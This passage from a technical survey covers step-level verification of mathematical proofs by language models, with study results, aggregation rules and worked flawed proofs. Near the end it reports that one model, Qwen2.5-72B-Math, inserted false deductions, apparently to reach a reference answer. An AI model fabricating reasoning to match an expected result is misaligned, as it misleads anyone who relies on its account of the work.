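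Ling and colleagues tested both arrangements with GPT-3.5 in 2023. For each of six problem sets, they used 50 sound solutions and 50 flawed examples. The figures below are averages over the six sets.

| What GPT-3.5 saw | Worked examples in the prompt | Catch rate | Pass rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, ordinary format | 2 | 7% | 97% | 52% |
| One step, with everything so far | 1 | 48% | 66% | 57% |
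| One step, with cited premises only | 1 | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| One step, with cited premises only | 0 | 31% | 75% | 53% |

When the checker was given one step at a time with only the cited premises, the catch rate rose from 7% to 54% and the pass rate fell from 97% to 85%. However, the format, the prompt and the splitting into steps also changed, so limiting the premises may not account for all of the difference.

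The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because only the visible premises differ. Hiding the other premises raised the pass rate by 19 points and the catch rate by 6. The calendar questions strongly affect these averages, since their pass rate rose from 26% to 90% and their catch rate fell from 76% to 56%. On the other five sets, the pass rate rose by 10 points on average and the catch rate by 12.

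The last row shows that removing the worked example from the prompt lowered average accuracy by 16 points, more than the 12 points lost by showing every earlier statement. If a team compares two ways of checking with different prompts, any difference in accuracy may therefore come from the prompts.

It is also unclear whether the flawed examples are whole solutions or single steps; the paper describes them both ways. This affects how to interpret the catch rate, because the checker has five chances to reject something in a five-step solution, perhaps for the wrong reason, but only one chance with a single step.

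The results also varied a great deal between problem sets. Given only the cited premises, GPT-3.5 caught 84% of the flawed examples from GSM8K and 76% from MATH, but 40% from the addition and subtraction problems and 6% from the letter puzzle. Ling and colleagues suggest that the method failed on the letter puzzle because each step depends on all the previous ones, so little can be left out.

Some of the individual failures are instructive:

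- One step calculated how long five people would take to paint a house by dividing 240 hours by 5. The 240 was not in the premises, and GPT-3.5 noticed this, but it passed the grounding check anyway and accepted the step.
- In another step, a baker sold 120 doughnuts at $2 each. The 120 was in the premises, but GPT-3.5 declared that it was not and rejected a valid step.
- Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and a problem asks how many pennies she has after her parents give her more. The solution converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The check did not catch this misreading of the question.

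The first two are plain mistakes by the checker, which a better model would make less often. The third is harder to fix, because the arithmetic is right if "pennies" means an amount of money. The checker needs the original wording of the problem to see that it means coins.

Ling and colleagues also looked at GSM8K problems where the vote among ten solutions was close. The check discarded 46% of the solutions with right answers and 41% of those with wrong answers. About three quarters of the discarded right-answer solutions contained faulty reasoning. The published shares imply that, among right-answer solutions, the check caught about 75% of those with faulty reasoning and passed 79% of those with sound reasoning. But most wrong-answer solutions still passed, which helps explain why the check did not improve the final answers.

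Smaller models were much worse at the same task. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, caught 29% of the flawed examples and passed 84% of the sound ones. After training on 2,000 step verdicts from GPT-3.5, it caught 74% but passed only 58%. The training mostly made it stricter, although its average accuracy rose from 57% to 66%.

### A closer test of hiding the rest

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a better test of context in 2025, because their baseline also judged one step at a time. In the baseline, the model was given the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and had to label that step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical error or an inherited error.

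Their own method uses two queries for each step. The first shows the step alone and asks whether it contains a miscalculation. The second shows the problem and the step's premises, which the model has identified beforehand, and asks whether the step follows. A program follows the premise links and marks a valid step as an inherited error if it depends on a faulty one. In the proof about 12, the first query would find no miscalculation in #5, the second should reject it, and the program would then mark #6 as an inherited error.

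The test used the 607 solutions from the premise-finding experiment. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled 2,134 of the steps as correct, 764 as containing an error of their own and 741 as inherited errors. The researchers checked 71 cases by hand, about 10% of the data, and found problems with five of the error labels. With labels this noisy, small differences between methods are unreliable.

On MATH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% when it saw everything before the step to 76.5% when it saw only the premises. The next table breaks down the results on GSM8K solutions with natural errors, which are errors the solver made itself.

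| Kind of step | GPT-4o, everything so far | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Error of its own | 48% | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| Inherited error | 13% | 45% | 12% | 58% |

The largest gains are for inherited errors, which are steps that look sound but rest on an earlier mistake. In the baseline, the model had to notice these itself. In the new method, a program marks them once the model has caught the earlier mistake and listed the right premises, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the model reads a step. They help anyone who needs to know which parts of a proof still hold, but a verdict on the whole proof depends only on catching the original mistake.

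The row for errors that originate in the step itself is therefore more informative. GPT-4o gained 7 points there and Llama 3.1 70B gained 14. Hiding text may not account for all of these gains, because either of the new method's two queries can reject a step. The second query also applies a stricter standard. It asks whether the step follows directly from its premises, while the baseline prompt told the model to call a statement correct unless it found a specific error.

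The stricter standard also led models to reject more correct steps. In MATH solutions with right answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, fell from 91% to 51% on the same solutions. This drop was large enough to lower its overall accuracy on MATH from 60% to 55%, the only overall decline among the 28 combinations of model and problem set.

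Ling and colleagues found the opposite effect on sound work, with GPT-3.5 accepting more of it when given less context. In both experiments, though, models on average caught more errors when given only the premises. Whether they also reject more sound steps seems to depend on the prompt, the model and the quality of the premise lists.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared natural errors with errors that GPT-4o had planted in correct solutions. When GPT-4o checked steps in GSM8K solutions given only their premises, it labelled 87% of the steps correctly in solutions with planted errors but only 65% in solutions with natural ones. Every model did better on planted errors, on all four problem sets and with both methods. Someone who tests a checker by inserting mistakes into correct proofs will probably overestimate how many real mistakes it catches.

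A checker can do worse when it sees too little of the solution. In an experiment for *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, GPT-5.4 mini judged each step of the Hard2Verify solutions with either the whole solution or only the problem statement. With only the problem statement, it was worse at both finding faulty steps and avoiding false alarms. Part of the reason is that Hard2Verify marks a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, which a checker cannot detect without seeing the earlier steps. The checker that saw only the problem statement was not given the step's premises either, so the experiment does not show how it would do with the premises alone.

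A reasonable compromise is to check a step first against its cited premises and the definitions and, if it fails, to check it again against everything earlier in the proof. If the step passes the second time, its list of premises was probably incomplete, and the author can correct it. Because the second check gives a bad step another chance to pass, the checker should have to name the missing premise. None of these experiments tested this two-stage check.

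### Having the checker write out the missing argument

A checker can do more than say whether a step looks right. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the model has to expand each step into a more detailed argument that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. If it cannot do this, the step may contain a gap. The model sorts everything the expanded argument uses into three groups:

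- Γ (gamma) contains statements from the proof itself, including assumptions that are still in force.
- Σ (sigma) contains results from outside the proof that are not trivial.
- T contains routine facts, such as basic algebra and rules of logic.

A step with conclusion a is valid if all the statements in these groups are sound and

Γ, Σ, T ⊢ a

where the symbol ⊢ means that a follows from what stands to its left.

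The paper illustrates this with the usual proof that √2 is irrational. One step concludes that a whole number a is even because a² is even. Here Γ contains "a² is even" and "a is a whole number", and Σ contains the general rule that a whole number is even if its square is. T is empty because the conclusion follows directly from the rule.

The same exercise exposes the mistake in step #5. Γ contains "4 divides n²" and "n is a whole number". To conclude "4 divides n", the model would have to put in Σ the rule that if 4 divides the square of a whole number, then 4 divides the number. The checker can test this rule once it is written out instead of being implied by the word "likewise". For step #6, Σ would contain the true rule that a number divisible by both 3 and 4 is divisible by 12.

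Every step starts as open. It becomes verified only if the expanded argument is complete and every outside result in it has a proof or a precise source. It becomes flawed only if the model identifies a specific error, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold. The model then re-examines the alleged flaw, and the step goes back to open if the objection was only about wording or an unstated convention. The model can look for sources online or divide a large step into smaller ones, but it may not replace the author's argument with a different one.

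A proof passes only if every step is verified. It is rejected if a flaw is confirmed or if five attempts in a row make no progress. A proof is therefore eventually rejected if a step stays unresolved, even though nobody has found anything wrong with that step.

The test set was 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems. Experts had judged 11 of them sound and 10 flawed. All four methods in the table used GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the checker also identified a faulty step.

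| Method | Catch rate | Pass rate | Right verdicts out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof grading | 77% | 76% | 16 |
| Whole-proof grading with a strict prompt | 80% | 67% | 15.3 |
| Plain sentence-by-sentence check | 90% | 82% | 18 |
| Expanding each step, with Γ, Σ and T | 100% | 73% | 18 |

The full method caught all ten flawed proofs, while whole-proof grading missed two or three. But the plain sentence-by-sentence check also reached 18 correct verdicts. It used the same repeated attempts and confirmation, but didn't sort the support for each step into groups. It accepted one more sound proof than the full method did, but missed one flawed proof. This difference is too small to support the paper's view that the extra constraints are indispensable. The results fit better with the simpler explanation that much of the gain came from working through the proof in small pieces over several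 attempts.

The three sound proofs that the full method rejected all relied on unstated conventions. One concerned a subgroup of a Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Experts assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition does not require this. The other two proofs divided by a matrix's diagonal entries. Experts assumed that these entries were positive, but the stated definition allowed them to be zero.

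A user can prevent some of these refusals by listing the field's conventions among the given facts. When the model received the assumption about linear groups and a reference solution, it verified the first of these proofs.

The method can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. In ten further runs on a shortened version of one flawed proof, it rejected the proof nine times. When it marked the faulty step as wrong, it objected that the step contradicted earlier statements. But the step was part of a proof by contradiction, so the author intended to reach a contradiction. The actual mistake was a false general claim about covering spaces, which the author had used to reach it.

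Another result makes the test harder to interpret. When prompted to find any flaws or significant gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs without this method. The paper suggests that Gemini may have seen material about First Proof during training, which is possible because the problems and much of the discussion are public. But the result may also mean that a well-worded prompt to a strong model is enough to check these proofs.

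### Proving a step in Lean

A program can check a single step if a model first translates it into a formal language. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a Lean statement with the step's premises as assumptions and its claim as the conclusion. Another model then tried to prove the statement. Each step has one of four outcomes: it needs no check, the translation fails, the prover finds a proof, or it finds none. If the translation is faithful, a proof is strong evidence for the step. Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence against it, since the translation may be wrong or the prover may have run out of attempts. A faithful translation of step #5 would be the statement that 4 divides n whenever 3 and 4 divide n², which has no proof because n = 6 is a counterexample. Proving that counterexample would settle the matter, but the method has no separate outcome for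 a statement that the prover can refute. Liu and colleagues also note that steps in geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean.

### A lemma used as if it said more

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 olympiad with an error in the proof of Lemma 5.1. An earlier result shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but the proof treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. A reader who remembers the earlier result only roughly could easily make the same mistake.

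In the query for Lemma 5.1, the earlier result is one of the statements the checker may assume. The checker's instructions are to trust such statements but check that the proof applies them correctly. It therefore accepted the earlier result but rejected the lemma's proof. This is one successful case, and a model that read the whole solution might also have found the mistake.

The method depends on wording each statement the same way in every query. Suppose the model that rewrote the solution had strengthened the earlier result to "all nonzero elements of S have the same sign". Lemma 5.1 should then pass its check, but the earlier result should fail, because its proof establishes only the weaker statement. The mistake could escape both checks only if the checker was given the weak form when examining the earlier result's proof and the strong form when examining Lemma 5.1. A program that copies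 each statement word for word into every query prevents this, but a model that summarises the premises afresh each time might not.

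## Turning step verdicts into a verdict on the proof

The simplest rule is to accept a proof only if every step passes its check. This matches the definition of a valid proof, in which every step must be valid. But checkers make mistakes, and under this rule one mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound proof.

### What the plain rule does to long proofs

Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound steps that the checker rejects. If its mistakes on different steps are independent, a sound proof with n steps passes with probability (1 − a)ⁿ:

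| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 1% |

A checker that accepts 98 of every 100 sound steps rejects about a third of sound 20-step proofs. Cutting a proof into smaller steps makes false rejection more likely, unless the share of sound steps the checker rejects falls roughly in proportion.

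Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is invalid and the checker catches it 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The proof passes only if the checker misses the bad step and raises no false alarm on the other 19, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 14%. The checker therefore rejects the proof about 86% of the time. It flags the bad step in 80% of cases, but in the other 6% it flags only sound steps, so an author would try to fix steps that were already correct. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the rejection rate to 92%, so a checker that is worse at judging steps can reject more invalid proofs.

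A checker's mistakes are seldom independent. If a proof leaves out a convention that its field takes for granted, the checker may object at every step that uses it. Suppose this leads the checker to reject a fifth of the steps in one sound proof in ten, and it raises no false alarms in the rest. The average false-alarm rate per step is still 2%, but 90% of sound 20-step proofs now pass, instead of the 67% expected if mistakes were independent. The pass rate can lie anywhere between 1 − na and 1 − a (here 60% and 98%), depending on how the false alarms cluster, so it has to be measured on whole proofs.

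### Checking each step several times

A model can give different verdicts on the same step, so one remedy is to ask it k times. A majority vote fails the step if more than half of the checks object, while the any-objection rule fails it if even one does. If d is the chance that a single check catches a bad step, the any-objection rule catches it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. If a is the chance that a single check objects to a good step, the rule also raises the false-alarm rate to 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. The table assumes that the checks are independent and that a is 2%.

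| Rule | Catches an error that one check spots 80% of the time | Catches an error that one check spots 30% of the time | Passes a sound 20-step proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check per step | 80% | 30% | 67% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | 98% |
| Any objection in three | 99% | 66% | 30% |

Majority vote makes a checker more likely to catch errors it usually spots and less likely to catch those it usually misses. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that errors in proofs tend to be the kind a model usually misses, and that a model rarely objects without good reason, so the any-objection rule should reject few sound proofs. In their tests, the any-objection rule kept improving with more checks while majority vote barely changed. However, Mahdavi and colleagues' step checks did reject sound proofs.

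The any-objection rule also saves work, because the program can stop at the first objection. Huang and colleagues use this in a method that checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter. A proof that draws an objection drops out after that round, so obvious errors take few checks to catch. All three rounds together take at most seven checks.

Repetition helps less if the model makes the same mistake each time. Ling and colleagues varied the number of votes per step on addition and subtraction problems:

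| Votes per step | Catch rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 86% |
| 3 | 38% | 90% |
| 5 | 38% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |

If each vote had an independent 38% chance of catching an error, a majority of three would have caught 32% of errors. The catch rate stayed the same, so GPT-3.5 was probably missing mostly the same errors each time. With about 50 examples of each kind, though, a single example changes the rate by two percentage points. Using a different model or prompt for each check should make the mistakes less alike.

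### Voting on steps and then on solutions

Ling and colleagues use the step vote in a larger procedure called unanimity-plurality voting. GPT-3.5 writes ten solutions to a problem and checks each step three times, taking the majority verdict. The procedure keeps only the solutions whose steps all pass and returns the most common final answer among them. If no solution remains, it can return "unknown" instead of a guess.

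The filter slightly lowered final-answer accuracy, but a proof checker is supposed to reject right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. The vote on answers can't help choose among proofs of a fixed claim, because they all end with the same conclusion.

Sampling several proofs and keeping one that passes does carry over, but it gives flawed proofs more chances to pass. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-step proof and each contains one bad step. With one check per step, a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, each attempt has a 14% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 77%. Three checks per step under the any-objection rule would cut this to about 2.5%, if all the checking mistakes were independent.

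### Letting a final model weigh the objections

Some objections are correct but don't matter, such as a complaint that the proof skips a line of routine algebra. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* therefore passes all the objections to a calibrating model, together with the original solution and a description of how strict to be. The model decides whether each objection is genuine, looks for errors that the earlier checks missed, and gives a verdict on every step of the original solution. For competition problems, it is instructed to be "strict but not pedantic", ignoring typos and omitted routine work but not an unjustified key lemma. An author preparing a paper for publication might ask for a stricter reading.

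Even a modest filter can change the result for whole proofs. If the calibrating model dismissed 80% of false alarms and upheld 95% of correct objections, the false-alarm rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of catching a bad step would fall from 80% to 76%. Sound 20-step proofs would then pass 92% of the time, up from 67%.

To test the calibrating model, the researchers gave it the same objections but told it to treat them all as true and only match them to the original steps. The pipeline then did worse than a single query that judged all the steps of the original solution. This shows that raw objections from separate checks can be a poor basis for a verdict. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of filtering out pedantry, because the restricted model also couldn't grade the steps afresh or report new errors.

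The calibrating model reads the whole solution, so a persuasive proof might lead it to dismiss a correct objection. Saving the dismissed objections lets a person check for this.

### Combining numeric scores

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step, for example 0.98 for a step that is almost certainly correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Another option is to use the lowest step score as the score for the whole proof.

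Multiplying the step scores penalises long proofs. A proof with nineteen steps scored 0.98 and one scored 0.3 has a product of 0.20, but so does a proof with eighty steps all scored 0.98, even though none of its steps looks suspicious. Taking the minimum step score separates these two proofs, at 0.3 and 0.98, but it gives a proof with one step scored 0.3 the same score as a proof with ten such steps.

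The choice between the product and the minimum may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. When steps that the human labellers would call "neutral" counted as correct, it picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When those steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The largest gap among the four versions is four problems.

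Averages are poor at revealing flaws because many good steps can hide a bad one. The 20 scores above average 0.95. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the minimum score was a much better indicator of validity than either the ordinary average or the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores).

The product also rewards leaving steps out. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, gives an example with four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product is 0.45. Deleting the step scored 0.7 raises the product to 0.65, even if the argument needs that step. A real PRM would rescore the shortened text and might detect the gap, so the study also tested seven scoring models on two problem sets. It used each model's scores to pick one of 32 solutions, then replaced one solution with a copy of another that had a step deleted, and picked again. The pick changed more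 often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It also changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 points. For the one scoring model whose accuracy the study compared in detail, the product and the geometric mean found right answers about equally often.

All of this assumes that each score is the probability that its step is correct. Some PRMs instead learn to estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from a given step, based on how often sampled continuations succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using only the last score from such a model, because each score already reflects the earlier steps and multiplying them would count the same uncertainty repeatedly.

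Turning a score into a verdict requires a cut-off. To label whole solutions for training smaller models, Lightman and colleagues rejected a solution if the PRM gave any step more than a 20% chance of being wrong. They set the cut-off that low because the PRM somewhat underestimated the chance that a step was wrong.

### Passing errors forward along the premise links

The rules so far give one verdict or score for the whole proof. If the steps cite their premises, a program can also identify which parts of a rejected proof still hold. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues follows the premise links to mark inherited errors. The table applies it to the false proof about 12, with two steps added at the end.

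| Step | Premises | Its own check | After passing errors forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| #3. 4 and 3 divide n² | #1 | Valid | Stands |
| #4. 3 divides n | #3 | Valid | Stands |
| #5. 4 divides n | #3 | Invalid | Invalid |
| #6. 12 divides n | #4, #5 | Valid | Inherited error |
| #7. 9 divides n² | #4 | Valid | Stands |
| #8. 144 divides n² | #6 | Valid | Inherited error |

One pass from top to bottom is enough, because premises always come before the steps that use them. The program has to treat inherited errors as errors when it reaches later steps. Otherwise it would miss #8, which cites only #6, and #6 passed its own check.

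If the author replaces #5, only #5, #6 and #8 need rechecking. A statement marked as an inherited error may still be true. For example, every line in the table is true when n = 12.

The links can also change the verdict on the whole proof. If the theorem were only that 9 divides n², the conclusion would rest on #1, #3, #4 and #7, and the mistake in #5 would not affect it. The plain rule would reject this proof, while a program that followed the links back from the conclusion could accept it. Ignoring unused steps also leaves fewer chances for false alarms. If 5 of 20 steps are unused, the pass rate at a false-alarm rate of 2% rises from 67% to 74%. But the premise lists have to be complete, because one missing link could make the program ignore an error in a step the conclusion depends on.

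*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a version for uncertain verdicts that does not need premise links. The checker goes through the steps in order and estimates how likely each is to follow from the statements kept so far. The program then keeps the step as a premise with that probability and otherwise drops it. It repeats the pass many times and averages the estimates for each step.

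Suppose the checker gives #5 a 10% chance of following from the earlier steps. The program keeps #5 in about a tenth of the passes, and #6 has the support it needs only in those passes. The average score for #6 is therefore about 10%, although #6 follows perfectly from its premises. Step #7 keeps its full score because it doesn't need #5.

ARES's statistical guarantee covers only sampling error. With enough passes, the averages are close to what infinitely many passes would give, even if the checker's own estimates are poor. For a 20-step proof, 335 passes are enough to bring every average within 0.1 of that value with 95% confidence. This takes up to 6,700 step checks, or fewer if the program reuses answers to identical queries.

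On long artificial chains of reasoning, ARES scored 90.3% on F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 27.6 percentage points ahead of other methods. On PRMBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, it did no better than a single query that judged all the steps together. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% and the single query 64.3%. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 63.6% and the single query 67.5%. The method seems most useful when one early mistake affects many later steps.

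### When one kind of mistake costs more

The right rule depends on the costs of the two mistakes and on how many incoming proofs are sound. The expected cost per proof is

share flawed × (1 − catch rate) × cost of a false acceptance + share sound × (1 − pass rate) × cost of a false rejection

The case for rejecting a proof on any single objection is stronger when errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of a set of 20-step proofs are sound and half have one bad step, and each step gets three independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate. If each check has an 80% chance of spotting the bad step, the any-objection rule is better than majority vote only when a false acceptance is at least about seven times as bad as a false rejection. If that chance is 30%, a false acceptance needs to be only slightly worse than a false rejection for the any-objection rule to be better.

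*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) measured a similar trade-off with three inexpensive models. The models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs, each as a whole and with a reference solution. Human graders had passed 341 of the proofs. The catch rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Catch rate | Pass rate |
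|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three models accept | 84% | 91% |
| All three models accept | 93% | 78% |

Requiring all three to accept rejected 62 more flawed proofs and 46 more sound ones. With this mix of proofs, unanimity is worthwhile even if a false acceptance is slightly less harmful than a false rejection. If 90% of the proofs had been sound, unanimity would have been worthwhile only if a false acceptance were at least about 13 times as harmful as a false rejection.

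False acceptance is usually the greater danger when other work will build on the proof, or when a program keeps sampling proofs until one passes. Those cases call for the any-objection rule, with several checks per step. False rejection matters more when sound proofs are rare and hard to produce, as with an open research problem. Majority vote or a calibrating model is then the better choice, and a person should read the rejected proofs, starting with the steps that drew objections.

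## Flawed proofs that pass a step check

If the given facts are true and every step is valid, every line of a proof is true, but the lines may still not prove the claim. The last line may answer a different question from the one asked, or the proof may omit a step it needs, which then goes unchecked. A checker that is shown only part of a proof can also miss the reason a step is wrong.

### Proving the wrong statement

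The pennies problem from Ling and colleagues is an example. Melanie starts with 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies, so she has 63 pennies. GPT-3.5 also counted the quarters as 250 pennies, which would bring the total to 313. That is the value of all her coins in cents, but the problem asked how many pennies she has.

A separate query that compares the problem with the statement proved can catch this kind of mistake. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems whose checker makes this comparison word by word before it verifies any step. For research-level proofs, the pipeline in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* checks whether the theorem at the head of the rewritten proof matches the assigned problem, using a query that leaves out the rest of the proof.

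Comparing the wording of the question with the model's copy of it would not have caught the misreading in the problem about Melanie's pennies. The Natural Program format has the model copy the question into its numbered list, so the two would match. The misreading begins in the first step after that. A better check would have the model state what the last line establishes ("her coins are worth 313 cents") and compare that with the question.

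Models also tend to place misreadings too late in a solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in student solutions. When a student had misunderstood a grade-school problem, the models usually pointed to a step well after the misunderstanding. They showed no such pattern with calculation mistakes.

### A case that nobody proved

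The following proof claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x:

- #1. x is a real number. (given)
- #2. To prove: x² ≥ x.
- #3. (by #1) If x ≥ 1, then x² ≥ x.
- #4. (by #1) If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ x.
- #5. (by #3, #4) The inequality holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

The claim is false, because x = ½ gives x² = ¼. Yet #3 and #4 are both valid, and the inequality holds in both cases. A checker that focuses on the mathematical content of #5 may accept it, since no line mentions the numbers between 0 and 1.

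The gap becomes visible if the last step has to state the claim itself and cite a premise that the cases cover every possibility:

- #5. (by #1) x ≥ 1 or x ≤ 0.
- #6. (by #3, #4, #5) x² ≥ x.

Now #6 is valid and #5 is plainly false. The new line has to cite #1 because whether #5 is true depends on what kind of number x is. If x were a whole number, #5 would be true and the proof would be sound.

The phrase "without loss of generality" can also hide missing cases. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C when x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. A model assumed "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1, then used calculus on the remaining expression. A second model, checking for logical gaps, accepted the solution because it showed all the derivatives.

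The assumption excludes the cases that matter. With y = z = 1 the expression is −x(1 − x)², which is never positive, so this case alone would give C = 0. The solution instead took the minimum, −4/27, dropped the minus sign, and answered 4/27. That happens to be correct, because x = ⅔, y = 0 and z = 1 give 4/27, but the solution never considered those values. The other cases don't reduce to y = z = 1, and the author would have had to explain why they do if the assumption had needed its own numbered step.

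### A symbol with two meanings

Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is always divisible by 4:

- #1. m is even. (given)
- #2. n is even. (given)
- #3. (by #1) m = 2k for some whole number k.
- #4. (by #2) n = 2k for some whole number k.
- #5. (by #3, #4) m + n = 4k, so 4 divides m + n.

The numbers 2 and 4 are a counterexample, since their sum is 6. The letter k stands for half of m in #3 and half of n in #4, but #5 uses k as if these were the same number. A checker that sees only the cited premises should accept #3 and #4, and may well accept #5 because the algebra looks right. A checker that sees the whole proof so far could flag at #4 that k already has a meaning. Hiding the rest of the proof reduces distraction but makes this mistake harder to detect.

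One remedy is to let the author introduce each symbol only once, with a program keeping the list. The author would then have to write n = 2j, which gives m + n = 2(k + j), and this does not show that the sum is divisible by 4. The author can reuse a symbol after a module ends if it was used only inside that module.

A wrong definition causes similar trouble, because every later step may follow from it. One of the flawed First Proof submissions incorrectly defined a "boundary piece", a concept from operator algebras. For these proofs, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* prompts the checker to confirm that the objects are well defined and to look up cited definitions online. The checker in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, also looks for vacuous statements, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions.

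### Citations that do not support the step

Ling and colleagues call it a grounding error when a step uses information that its cited premises do not contain. A strict checker will reject such a step even if it is sound, as in the rain problem, while a lenient one, like GPT-3.5 in the painting problem, may accept it even if the extra information is false.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a system that rewrites solutions as explicit steps before auditing them. If a step relies on a condition that is not yet in the proof, the rewriting model must first add the condition in a separate step and justify it. The checker can then reject the added step if the condition is false.

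Theorems from outside the proof need a different check. The theorem may not exist, or the proof may ignore one of its conditions, such as by applying Euclid's lemma, which requires a prime, to 4. A checker given only the proof has to rely on memory to notice either error.

The checker in *QED* compares each cited statement with its source word for word and confirms that the proof meets all of the statement's conditions. Each condition must appear in the proof as a separate subgoal, so an author can't omit one by citing the theorem only by name. The prompt in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* includes a warning against treating a statement as confirmed because it "looks standard or plausible".

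### Circular arguments

Suppose Lemma A states that n is even, and its proof cites Lemma B, which states that n + 1 is odd. The proof of Lemma B cites Lemma A. A checker that may assume the cited lemmas should accept both proofs even if n is odd, although neither lemma has been proved because each depends on the other.

In a numbered list of steps, the ban on citing later steps already prevents circular reasoning. If the proof uses named lemmas instead, a program can check for circularity by listing them and repeatedly crossing out any lemma that doesn't depend on one still on the list. If lemmas remain and none can be crossed out, they contain a circular dependency. The prover in *TCSAlgBench* may cite one of its own subgoals in a direct proof only if that subgoal already counts as proved.

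These checks depend on the citations being complete. They will miss a step that assumes the claim in different words without citing anything, or one that cites a famous theorem whose usual proof relies on the claim. To find those, the checker needs to see the claim and look for steps that assume it.

### Mistakes that a rewrite adds or removes

A model that rewrites a proof may repair it in the process, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factorisation, or add new mistakes. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models a wrong student solution and a reference solution, and asked for a corrected version that kept the student's approach. In a hand-checked sample of 90 outputs, most models made accurate corrections more than 93% of the time, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math did so only 70% of the time. It often left the student's first mistake in place and added false deductions later, apparently to reach the reference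 answer.

The models in this experiment were supposed to correct the solution, so the figures don't measure how often a model damages a proof when it only has to reformat it. Still, they suggest that the model doing the reformatting shouldn't see the reference solution.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* requires every mathematical sentence of the original proof to appear word for word in at least one step. A text search can find sentences that the model deleted or changed, but not ones it added. The program should therefore store the model's explanations separately from the original text, so that the checker does not attribute them to the author.

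### Does a tidy layout sway the checker?

A proof with a citation on every line looks careful even if the citations are wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether this appearance makes models more lenient. In the closest study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as unjustified uses of lemmas in polished solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Four models, given the correct solution and a marking scheme, graded 48 of these flawed solutions on a 7-point scale. Three of them gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

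The proofs' polish may have helped the errors go unnoticed. But the experiment had no untidy versions of the same proofs, so the models may have missed the errors anyway. Appearance can also be a clue to correctness, since formatting marks help predict which proofs in the Open Proof Corpus are correct.

Presenting the same flawed proofs as unnumbered prose and as numbered steps, then comparing the catch rates, tests whether the format affects how many flaws a checker catches. Another test is to replace the citations in sound proofs with the numbers of random earlier steps. If the pass rate doesn't drop sharply, the checker is ignoring the citations.

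### Which errors models make most often

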